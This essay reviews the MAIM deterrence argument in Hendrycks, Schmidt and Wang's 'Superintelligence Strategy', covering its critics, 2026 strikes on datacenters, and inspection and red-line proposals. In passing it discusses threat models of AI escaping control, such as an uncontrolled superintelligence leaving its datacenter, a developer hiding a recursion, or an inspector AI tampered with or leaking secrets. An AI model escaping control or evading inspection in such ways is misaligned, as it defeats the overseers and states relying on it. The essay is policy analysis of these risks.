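# "Superintelligence Strategy" by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang: deterrence by sabotage, datacenter verification and chip tracking

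## The paper and its argument that states will not let a rival build superintelligence alone

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 policy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, examines what superintelligence would mean for national security. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and several leading AI companies are openly trying to build it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if a state seeks sole control of such a system, its rivals will sabotage the effort. They call this situation, and the deterrence it produces, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

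The paper appeared in March 2025 in a short version for general readers and a longer "Expert Version". At the time, Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Hendrycks still runs the Center. In November 2026 he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, hours after he had stopped advising several AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Schmidt took over the rocket company Relativity Space in 2025 (Space Daily, 2026, *In June 2026, Relativity Space*). Wang now leads Meta's effort to build superintelligence, as its chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*).

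MAIM is the deterrence part of a strategy that also includes nonproliferation and competitiveness. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes all three. Deterrence is aimed at rival great powers, which have the means to build superintelligence and to stop each other from building it. Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. For this part, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments track high-end AI chips, that developers build in safeguards against misuse, and that both guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Competitiveness covers what states may still race to develop, such as military uses of AI and a domestic chip industry that would soften the shock of an invasion of Taiwan.

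In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks used virology to explain the division. An AI with expert skill in virology would be very useful to a terrorist but of much less interest to a superpower, so the great powers have reason to cooperate in keeping it out of circulation and would have little reason to sabotage each other over it. The parts of the strategy do conflict over security. Nonproliferation requires secure model weights, but Hendrycks also said that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, damage American competitiveness and make relations between states less stable. The strategy therefore seems to need security that can stop a criminal gang but doesn't prevent China from monitoring American AI projects.

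### Recursion and strategic monopoly

"Superintelligence Strategy" bases its case for sabotage on an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. It does not treat human researchers' use of AI to speed up their own work as a reason for sabotage. In its illustration, developers start with a single AI that can do world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, then make 10,000 copies of it. Multiplying the two gives the labour of a million researchers, but Hendrycks and colleagues assume only a tenfold overall speedup, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year. This lower figure leaves a lot of room for bottlenecks, such as the chips and time that experiments need. It is still an assumption, not a measurement, and much of what follows depends on it.

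A recursion matters to other states because it might give one state a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance over all others, including the ability to neutralise their nuclear deterrents. Nuclear deterrence works as long as a country can absorb an attack and still strike back. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI-driven weapons research could take that ability away, for example by producing sensors that make the oceans transparent and expose submarines, ways to track mobile missile launchers, or a missile defence that works.

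### Why rivals would act early

If one state starts a recursion and keeps control of the resulting system, it can use that system against every other state. Promises would not remove other states' fear. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that Russia would not be reassured if America said the system was for peaceful purposes only.

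If the state loses control of its superintelligence, everyone is in danger, including the state itself and its allies. In the podcast, Hendrycks said that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think this could happen. Wang, by then at Meta, expressed a similar concern in a November 2026 post quoted by Lichtenberg, in which he doubted that people could stay in charge of AI systems allowed to improve themselves without limits.

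A rival therefore does not need to know which outcome is more likely, since it loses in both. But it must act before the project is finished. A state that already controls a superintelligence could presumably protect itself from sabotage, and destroying a datacenter may not stop an uncontrolled system that has already left it. While the project still depends on large datacenters and the power plants beside them, a rival can disable it with anything from a covert cyberattack to a missile strike. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls any such act a maiming attack.

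The argument fails if some third outcome is tolerable. A rival that expects to keep pace, or to steal the finished model, has less reason to risk a war. The argument is also limited to bids for control by a single state, and Hendrycks acknowledged in the interview that states might accept a superintelligence project if its benefits were clearly shared or several governments were in charge.

### Why not race, and why not leave it alone?

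For the same reason, the paper rejects two strategies then popular in the United States. The first, a hands-off strategy, would put no restrictions on AI developers, chips or model weights. Its supporters hold that any requirement, even a test of whether a model can help to build weapons, would slow American companies and let China win. Hendrycks and colleagues do not consider this a coherent security policy, because it would let adversaries buy the chips and rogue actors download the models, and it includes no way to respond to a rival's recursive AI development.

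In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a version of the monopoly strategy, a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. "Superintelligence Strategy" objects that such a plan works only if China and Russia accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of an uncontrolled AI, without trying to stop it. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the project could not be kept secret, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar datacenter in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers vanished. Many of those researchers are Chinese nationals, and a project that excluded them would lose much of its talent. Hendrycks also thought that competition with China had become too close for the United States to count on a substantial lead.

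### A description or a proposal

The paper makes the descriptive claim that a state's bid for dominance would already provoke sabotage, and the normative claim that states should preserve this situation and make it more stable. It is inconsistent about the descriptive claim. According to the abstract, MAIM "already describes" the situation of the AI superpowers, but an answer in the paper's FAQ says that such a regime "may soon exist". Two weeks after publication, Hendrycks was even more cautious, telling Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world "might be at later" and that he did not think the idea was on China's radar.

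Wildeford and Delaney, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, complained that the paper blurs description and proposal. Their article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, assesses only the descriptive claim. A commenter who defended the paper beneath their article conceded that the paper could have been clearer, and restated both claims. In the commenter's version, MAIM as a description means that states can already spy on and cripple AI projects that need vast amounts of centralised computing power, and have a motive to do so when a rival pulls far ahead. The proposal is that states should preserve that vulnerability when technology or secrecy starts to erode it.

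This version is weaker than the wording "already describes", but it is easier to defend, because states can have the capability and motive for sabotage without having acted. In a comment under the Center for AI Safety newsletter, a reader relays the writer Robert Wright's point that, going by current AI projections, a rational adversary of the United States should have begun sabotage by now. The reader wonders whether the apparent lack of sabotage means that adversaries are counting on espionage instead.

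### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025, Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* split the descriptive claim into three premises and assigned each a probability. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) In the argument, the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur, though the logic would apply to other pairs of states.

Delaney puts a 70% probability on the premise that China will expect near-total disempowerment, meaning the fall of the Communist Party or the loss of great-power status, if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This is mainly a forecast of whether Beijing will recognize the threat. Chinese intelligence can follow American projects closely, and Delaney expects Beijing's understanding to grow as the effects of AI become plain. But the Chinese establishment may find talk of a decisive advantage too futuristic to act on, and influential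 people in China are more inclined than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence.

If China expects this, Delaney thinks it 60% likely that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. The case for the premise is that China could not trust a dominant United States to respect its sovereignty and leave its government alone. Washington could hardly make a binding promise to do so in advance, since the usual international pressures would no longer constrain it once it was dominant. China might still hold back because it fears escalation, hopes to catch up, or sees no obvious moment to strike. Delaney finds the strategic logic strong but expects a government to have trouble deciding to start. Attacks on American datacenters would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

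The last premise is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney again puts the probability at 60%, reasoning that Americans care far more about avoiding a major war than about dominating the world, and that a determined China could do serious damage without nuclear weapons. China might also offer to slow its own programme in return. But the premise could fail if American developers moved into hardened or dispersed sites, if hawks treated a settlement as surrender, or if Washington took the Chinese threats for a bluff.

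Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney describes this as "taking these three premises as largely independent", but the calculation doesn't need that assumption if each 60% is conditional on the premises before it, as their wording implies. Independence matters only if the figures were estimated separately. In that case the chance that all three premises hold could be anything from zero, if they tend to exclude one another, to 60%, if they tend to come true together. Delaney notes one such link, which is that China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, so whatever makes the Americans unlikely to yield also makes the sabotage less likely. Even without such links, moving each input by ten points in the same direction changes the result to about 15% or about 39%.

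The 25% also covers only part of what the paper claims. Delaney counts the premise about sabotage as true only if attacks cause the delay. But when deterrence works best, there are no attacks, because the leading state expects them and never races. Delaney mentions this possibility but leaves it out of the multiplication. The multiplication also omits Russia, which may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Both omissions suggest that the chance of some MAIM-like restraint is higher than 25%.

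Whether states should want MAIM is a separate matter, and Delaney approaches it by comparing three futures. In one, MAIM leads to nuclear war. In another, it leads to a negotiated slowdown, whose value is the chance of solving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that America and China share. In the remaining one China does nothing, and the value is the chance of solving alignment without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future under American dominance. Let *e* be the chance that MAIM ends in war and *W* the value of that outcome. Then, on this simplified picture, MAIM is the better choice when

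(1 − *e*) × P(alignment with slowdown) × V(shared future) + *e* × *W* > P(alignment without slowdown) × V(American future).

A fairly large *e* is acceptable to someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without a long pause, but not to someone who expects alignment to go well anyway or who fears nuclear winter most. Delaney does not assign numbers to the terms.

### Would superintelligence bring dominance?

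The rest of the argument depends on the 70% premise, since a China that does not fear disempowerment has no reason to risk a war. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would make one country dominant. Their simplest objection is that AI may keep improving without a sudden jump, so that nobody gets far ahead. In 2025, they estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. The gap is still small as of December 2026. The best models with openly downloadable weights are Chinese, and they trail the strongest public American models by some months. This comparison leaves out the more capable systems that leading laboratories have not released, so the real gap may be wider.

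Hendrycks and Khoja reply that trailing by only months should not reassure a rival once recursion begins. In the paper's example, the leader starts a recursion six months before its rival, and research then runs ten times faster. By the time the rival starts its own, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. If both then advance at the same speed, the rival remains six months behind on the calendar but five years behind in capability. This also explains how Hendrycks can consistently argue that the American lead is too thin for a Manhattan Project yet large enough to frighten China. The lead is small and could change hands before a recursion, but afterwards it could be decisive for whichever side held it.

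The reply is good if the speedup is real and lasts. If research gets harder as fast as the AI researchers get better, the five years shrink. In the November post that Lichtenberg quotes, Wang wrote that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, but he named experimentation among the remaining obstacles. One would expect the need for experiments to slow down a process in which AI improves AI.

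Theft could also close the gap. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive even with a weaker industry of its own. Delaney later added that a country with fewer chips may not be able to do as much with the same model. A stolen copy also helps only if the thief gets it in time, and gets another each time the leader moves on. The commenter who defended the paper counted theft as arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between states. That saves the theory, but it also means that China has no need to destroy anything if a quiet theft is enough to restore the balance.

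Nuclear weapons raise a harder objection. A state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable an entire arsenal before the other side noticed. An attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still invite devastating retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja base their case on a state's ability to develop and field new breakthroughs faster than anyone else can respond, rather than on any single weapon. That is plausible over several years, but the longer timescale gives other states more time to react, and no one yet has a strategic monopoly over a state whose deterrent survives.

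The argument depends partly on the speed of takeoff. In a very fast takeoff, China might not notice until it was too late to respond, and in a very slow one, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would give China both reason to fear a US lead and time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections give the same range for how long a recursion would take to produce superintelligence.

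Hendrycks and Khoja also make an argument that does not depend on predicting the technology correctly. They write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that no state can base its security on the hope that those companies are wrong. This is a persuasive reason for China to spy on American laboratories and prepare cyberattacks against them, but a less persuasive reason to launch one. Wildeford and Delaney think a government would have to be very confident that the danger was real before it reacted with such hostility, and a fear that the companies might be right falls well short of that.

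## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

A government that fears a rival's AI project and is willing to attack it still needs a threat that would make the rival stop. Hendrycks and colleagues think states have plenty to threaten with, and they rank the options by severity in an escalation ladder.

### The ladder and how to keep it stable

The lowest rung is espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building and where. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil the work, and then overt cyberattack, which damages a datacenter or its power supply. Physical strikes on datacenters are a rung higher, though Hendrycks and colleagues think states would probably not need them. At the top, a state widens the hostilities and threatens things unrelated to AI.

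Escalating in this order gives the rival a chance to back down at each step. It also suits an attacker that has to try the milder methods to learn how well they work. But escalation can lead to war if the two sides understand the ladder differently, because a government whose datacenters come under cyberattack may think a general offensive has begun. "Superintelligence Strategy" therefore recommends that the great powers make the ladder known to each other in advance. It also recommends that they build large datacenters far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people and the victim could see that it was limited.

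The most unusual recommendation in "Superintelligence Strategy" is that states leave their AI projects open to attack by not burying their datacenters or otherwise hardening them. It follows the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. Both stayed vulnerable, so neither could expect to start a nuclear war without suffering retaliation.

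They also argue that hardening datacenters would fail. Building underground takes three to five times as long as building a normal datacenter, so a two-year project would take six to ten. It would also raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The delay is the better argument, because a country that leads by months could lose its lead during the extra years of construction. The cost is not prohibitive next to the trillion-dollar datacenter that Hendrycks imagined for an American Manhattan Project. A state that expected a long contest might still start digging early. An agreement would have some use here, since the digging alone would alarm the state's rival.

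### Pre-emption and retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney examine how closely MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction. They list seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation so likely that nobody strikes first. They judge that MAIM does not meet four of them and that it is unclear whether it meets the other three.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear launch | Missing: AI progress is gradual |
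| Visibility | States see the missiles coming | Missing: projects could move out of sight |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | Missing: attackers can imitate others |
| Surviving forces | Enough weapons survive to strike back | Unclear |
| Reliable effect | Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Unclear: developers can rebuild or relocate |
| Control of the weapon | Warheads do nothing until someone launches them | Unclear: an AI might escape control |
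| Mutual understanding | Both sides know all of the above | Missing so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of pre-emption, in which a state disables a rival's AI project once it sees an imminent danger and before anyone has used the AI as a weapon. MAIM therefore does not require forces that can survive a first strike. It does not require attribution either, because a state can fear sabotage without being able to prove who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja add that nuclear deterrence has held even though reality has strained its assumptions, and that MAIM only has to last for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

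The reply works for surviving forces but only partly for attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja also want the early rungs of the ladder to show a state's growing discomfort, and an attack can't do that if the victim blames the wrong country or mistakes the damage for a technical fault. The reply doesn't help with reliability at all. Pre-emption has to meet a higher standard than nuclear retaliation, because it has to stop the project and not just hurt the attacker.

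In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues that the comparison with the Cold War counts against MAIM. He says the Cold War didn't become a direct war because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a standing policy. The analogy with the ABM Treaty has the same problem. The treaty left cities exposed, but missiles on submarines remained safe, so neither side gained much by striking first. A ban on hardening datacenters exposes what the other side wants to destroy and has to destroy early.

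### Denial and punishment

David Abecassis sets aside the nuclear comparison and asks what any deterrent needs. His essay, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. It draws partly on Mazarr's earlier work and arrives at seven conditions:

1. The rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
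2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It has a credible capability to carry out the threat.
5. It has a credible will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival could gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

The conditions on red lines depend on what states can observe of each other's projects. The other four conditions would matter even if states could observe those projects perfectly.

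Whether the capability is credible depends on what the threat is meant to achieve. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond that failure. MAIM is mainly a strategy of denial, since most of the ladder consists of attacks on the AI project itself. Abecassis doubts that such attacks could do more than delay the project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if someone tampers with it.

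Hardware is harder to replace, but it is also hard to destroy all of it. Abecassis gives an estimate that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI chips would be harder to attack in some ways, because they are spread over different sites, differ in design and belong to different companies. Operators who noticed an attack could cut it short, if necessary by turning off the power. It is also difficult to reach enough of the hardware with missiles and drones.

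His other evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis. In two of these, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both continued more slowly. Abecassis has not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development.

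None of this is strong evidence. Abecassis calls the sample of games limited, and their outcomes depend on what the organisers and players assume about sabotage. Stuxnet is a single case, and its makers wanted to stay hidden. A state that wasn't trying to hide could do much more damage. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to a weakness outside the datacenters, the supply chain for advanced chips, which they think powerful states could block for months or years. That would still be a delay, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to.

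A delay may not satisfy the condition on potency, because a government that shares the paper's view of the stakes will probably accept some setbacks. Abecassis infers that, to deter, the threat would have to extend to broader attacks on a rival's economy or armed forces. The top rung of the ladder already allows for such attacks, but they would shift MAIM from denial to punishment, which deterrence theorists usually regard as less stable and more likely to escalate.

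Abecassis finds reasons both to expect and to doubt that governments would respond to the threat. Governments often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter one even where the expected value favoured the gamble, which helps MAIM. But fear of losing to a rival can make leaders reckless. And because private companies do most of the work, a government may feel that letting them continue is the cautious course and that stepping in would throw away its chance of winning.

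### Whether stopping costs less than being stopped

Days after the paper appeared, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the logic of denial more directly in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they write that halting would bring a state "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because it loses its programme either way.

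A little algebra shows how much follows from this. Let *p* be the chance that sabotage ends the project, *G* the value of winning the race, *L* the value of going without superintelligence, and *c* any extra cost that racing brings. A state that halts gets *L*. A state that races can expect *p* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *G* − *c*. Racing is therefore the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × (*G* − *L*) > *c*.

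If *c* is zero, as the RAND argument implies, then any chance of success is a reason to race, and only certain sabotage would remove it. If the gain from winning is a hundred times the extra cost, sabotage has to succeed at least 99% of the time. A threat that falls short of this must make *c* much larger, which is Abecassis's slide to punishment in another form. (A government that expected to lose control of its own superintelligence would set *G* below *L* and would need no deterring.)

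However, *c* is probably not zero. MAIM's gravest threats are against an intelligence recursion, not AI in general, so a state that stops short of a recursion keeps its datacenters and existing models. A state that goes ahead could lose them, along with the money it spent, and perhaps end up at war. The RAND comparison would be much stronger against a threat to attack all advanced AI. Halting also looks better if the rival halts too, since *L* is then the value of a stalemate rather than of falling behind.

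### Would a state carry out the threat?

The RAND researchers also doubt that states could carry out the threat. As Mazarr restates their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The strength of this objection depends on the number of targets. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a recursion would need a few enormous sites, which a state could plausibly disable. If developers learned to spread the work over many smaller datacenters, the number of targets would be closer to Mazarr's figure.

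Mazarr adds that the threat of sabotage gives the leading state a reason to develop superintelligence faster, since a finished system could block the attack. He and his coauthors feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for the decisive moment.

A threat also fails if the victim can answer with a worse one. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings to show that a vague threat can deter, since no state has taken down the US power grid by cyberattack. But if vague warnings protect the grid, they might also deter sabotage of American datacenters.

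Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes a similar view of the will to act in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. He argues that MAIM requires common knowledge. Every major player must believe that superintelligence is a real prospect, that another power believes it too, and that this power would escalate until it succeeded or brought on total war. Past cases give little reason for such confidence. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a nuclear bomb is a much clearer danger than an AI project.

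Mowshowitz accepts that a well-resourced sabotage campaign might delay a project by some months, but he isn't sure that it would, or how much the delay would matter. He expects sabotage by insiders to get harder as AIs take over more of the work and check it for errors, and he thinks missile strikes on many datacenters would probably lead to full-scale war. He also notes that states have often done the reverse of what the paper recommends, hiding important sites or placing them among civilians. He finds it strange to treat MAIM as the default, but thinks governments should prepare the option in case they need it.

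Two of the RAND critics, Mazarr and Mueller, have since proposed strategies that rely on protection instead. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and to disperse, conceal and harden their AI infrastructure so that neither is tempted to try. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

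Such plans remove the temptation to strike first, but they also remove the restraint on a state that wants to dominate. Mazarr can accept this because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no moment when one country pulls decisively ahead. If he is wrong, hardened datacenters would protect the project that other states fear most.

### What an imperfect threat could do

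In response to these criticisms, Hendrycks and Khoja lower the standard that MAIM has to meet. They argue that the threat would be useful even against a rival that pursued superintelligence at all costs. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection even if no attack came, leaving less for research. States could attach their gravest threats to the most dangerous methods, above all recursion, which would give the rival a reason to choose safer ones. If the rival hardened its sites while refusing talks or inspections, it would confirm its intentions, and other states could justify stronger action.

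The best-supported part of the argument is that sabotage slows a race. In Abecassis's own exercises, both sides continued at a reduced speed. The value of the slowdown depends on how states use the time and whether it affects both sides. If sabotage delays each country by six months, the leader keeps its lead.

Steering is more doubtful. It works only if developers have a safer route that is nearly as good, and if rivals can tell which route they have taken. A developer might respond to a threat against recursion by hiding the recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja say little about going further, only that states could consider "sober next steps", which presumably lie near the top of the ladder. So against a determined rival, their argument also ends in something close to punishment. They do not expect this to happen, because they doubt that any state would persist against such a response.

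MAIM is more plausible under this defence because it is expected to achieve less. If both powers keep racing under constant sabotage, their progress may slow, but the threat of sabotage will not have deterred them from trying.

### Attacks on datacenters in 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit datacenters belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute regards this as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

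The practice spread to the war in Ukraine in the autumn. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) cites media reports that Russia had been attacking Ukrainian datacenters since mid-September. In October Ukrainian drones struck three datacenters of the Russian technology company Yandex, including its largest, which has a design capacity of 63 megawatts. Later that month a Russian ballistic missile wrecked a Ukrainian site, and its owner, Datagroup, said it could not restore operations there, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

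These attacks show that large datacenters are easy to hit. They also fit the view that strikes delay work more than they prevent it. Repairs at Yandex will reportedly take months (RFE/RL, *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*). Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), writes that Russia will struggle to replace the American-designed chips in Yandex's supercomputers. AWS concluded in September that it could not recover data held only at two of its damaged sites, but most of its customers had already resumed work elsewhere. A frontier training project would be harder to move than a bank's website, so these cases probably understate how much a strike could disrupt one.

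The motives differed from those in the MAIM argument, since nobody was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. Iranian state media said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the American military, according to torre.news' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky presented the strike on Yandex as a response in kind to Russian attacks. This retaliation didn't end the exchange, since the missile hit Datagroup less than two weeks later. Martin expects the strikes on Yandex to have minimal effect on the global AI race, in which Russia is years behind.

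All these attacks also took place in wars that were already under way, so they can't show whether a strike on a datacenter would start a war between two nuclear powers at peace, the risk that worries Mowshowitz and the RAND researchers. They do show how far the effects can spread. Yandex's datacenters run everyday services as well as AI, and Martin describes Russians who could not make payments or find their way around the streets. Building the datacenters in remote places would not have prevented this. To keep a maiming attack limited, states would have to separate AI development from ordinary cloud computing as well as from cities.

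The clearest sign of anything like deterrence is in the Gulf. Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus originally meant to cover ten square miles, and Martin writes that the project is now reportedly under review. If the threat prompted the review, it has affected where a company is willing to build, which is a much smaller effect than persuading a great power to give up superintelligence.

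The strikes may matter more for their effect on what governments regard as normal. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney wrote that the world saw missile attacks on datacenters as unacceptable, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that norms would adapt. The military historian Phillips O'Brien now thinks they have. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026), he expects states to treat datacenters as legitimate targets from now on, even in conflicts short of war. But the norm has shifted because datacenters are useful to economies and armies, not because governments have come to see building superintelligence as an act of aggression.

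## How rivals would see what is happening in each other's datacenters

A state that threatens to sabotage only dangerous AI projects needs a way to recognise one. From outside, a datacenter that runs chatbots for the public looks much like one in which AIs are designing their successors. Both are large, draw a lot of power and hold the same kinds of chips. A state that can't tell them apart may attack a harmless datacenter or leave a dangerous one alone. Poor observation also weakens the deterrent, because a rival that expects an attack whatever it does gains nothing by holding back.

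Hendrycks and colleagues name four things that would make the standoff more stable. A state can carry out two of them, espionage and sabotage, alone. The other two, mutual verification by agreed means and joint off-switches for AI projects, require states to cooperate. They include sabotage partly because a state that can disable a project with a cyberattack has less reason to use missiles.

### From espionage to AI inspectors

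Governments can spy on rival AI projects without permission. Hendrycks and colleagues think one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. Stolen messages can reveal what researchers are planning and how well their latest models work. But spies see only the parts of a project they have broken into, and their government has to trust that what they found wasn't planted.

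"Superintelligence Strategy" cites the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for agreed transparency. Under the treaty, states allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. Similar flights would reveal a large datacenter, its cooling equipment and its power supply, but not what its chips were computing, so the precedent is more useful politically than technically. States might normally worry that a rival would use the pictures to choose targets, but that matters less under MAIM because they are supposed to leave their datacenters vulnerable anyway.

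Inspectors inside the building could learn far more, including commercial and military secrets, so states have good reason to keep them out. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival can use the threat of a maiming attack to demand entry. A state with a harmless datacenter might agree, since an inspection could spare it an attack. The inspecting state would still have to trust that the host had declared all its sites and had not changed what it was running for the visit.

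Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AIs to inspect datacenters so that inspections reveal less, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. An AI would read code and commands on site and report only a verdict, such as whether the facility was creating new destabilising models. Human inspectors could not easily read the same material without remembering or leaking secrets.

This arrangement would still require a lot of trust. The inspecting state has to believe that the host has not tampered with the AI or shown it false code, and the host has to believe that the AI has no hidden way to send secrets out. Both have to accept the AI's judgement, and if it gives only a verdict, they have little to examine if they disagree.

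AI companies are developing something similar for their customers using confidential computing, in which hardware protections keep data hidden even from the company that processes it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, an automated safety review that discloses only predefined, limited signals. The paper argues that limits on output are not enough and that users should be able to inspect each disclosure. A state under inspection would probably want the same right. Inspecting a state's datacenter would be harder, though, because the state would control the building and could spend years trying to defeat the hardware.

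Joint off-switches would require less information but even more trust. Hendrycks and colleagues mention them when discussing how to maintain MAIM, but don't give a design. If a rival could operate the switch, each state would have to trust the other not to use it in an unrelated crisis and to protect it from hackers. An undeclared datacenter without the switch would keep running.

### The proposed red line

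Abecassis's first three conditions for deterrence require a red line that a rival can't get around and that other states can monitor and communicate. In a post on X that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expected such a recursion to take months and thought rivals could detect and disrupt it.

That line is fairly easy to communicate. Abecassis doubts that it would work, because developers can approach it in small steps. AI speeds up research a little more with each new model, and no single step is large enough to justify an attack. States could draw the line earlier, at the development of models capable of automating research, but a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too, so such models need not come from a special project. Developers themselves have trouble predicting a model's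 abilities, which can also improve after testing, and a foreign government would have to judge them from a distance.

The warning might also come too late. If the AIs needed for a recursion are already doing permitted software work, a state could quickly switch them to AI research. Abecassis notes that some people expect a recursion to move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they expect a recursion to last months to years, which would leave time to disrupt it. If the line still proved too close to the danger, states could use the same inspections to enforce earlier lines. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. They point out that laws constrain people with deliberately vague words such as "reasonable", and that tax law, which avoids such words, is particularly fragile. States could start with a vague line and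 sharpen it through talks.

Vagueness is less of a problem when everyone can see what has happened. A court hears the evidence before it applies a vague word like "reasonable". After a cyberattack takes down a power grid, the victim knows the grid is down, and only its response is in doubt. But a rival may not know whether an intelligence recursion has occurred at all.

Abecassis finds a circularity here as well. According to "Superintelligence Strategy", states would win inspections by threatening to attack whoever crosses the red line, but they may need inspections to see whether anyone has crossed it. He suggests that states could avoid this problem by threatening targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, or with no link to AI at all. He adds that such threats seem unprecedented and that states have reason to resist this kind of blackmail.

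A government that steals messages pointing to an intelligence recursion can demand to inspect the site before resorting to an attack. But the demand is only as convincing as the intelligence behind it, so this option works best for governments with excellent spies, which have the least need for inspectors.

### How far AI research is automated

Leading laboratories are already approaching the line in small steps. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that its AI agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. It also says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor autonomously.

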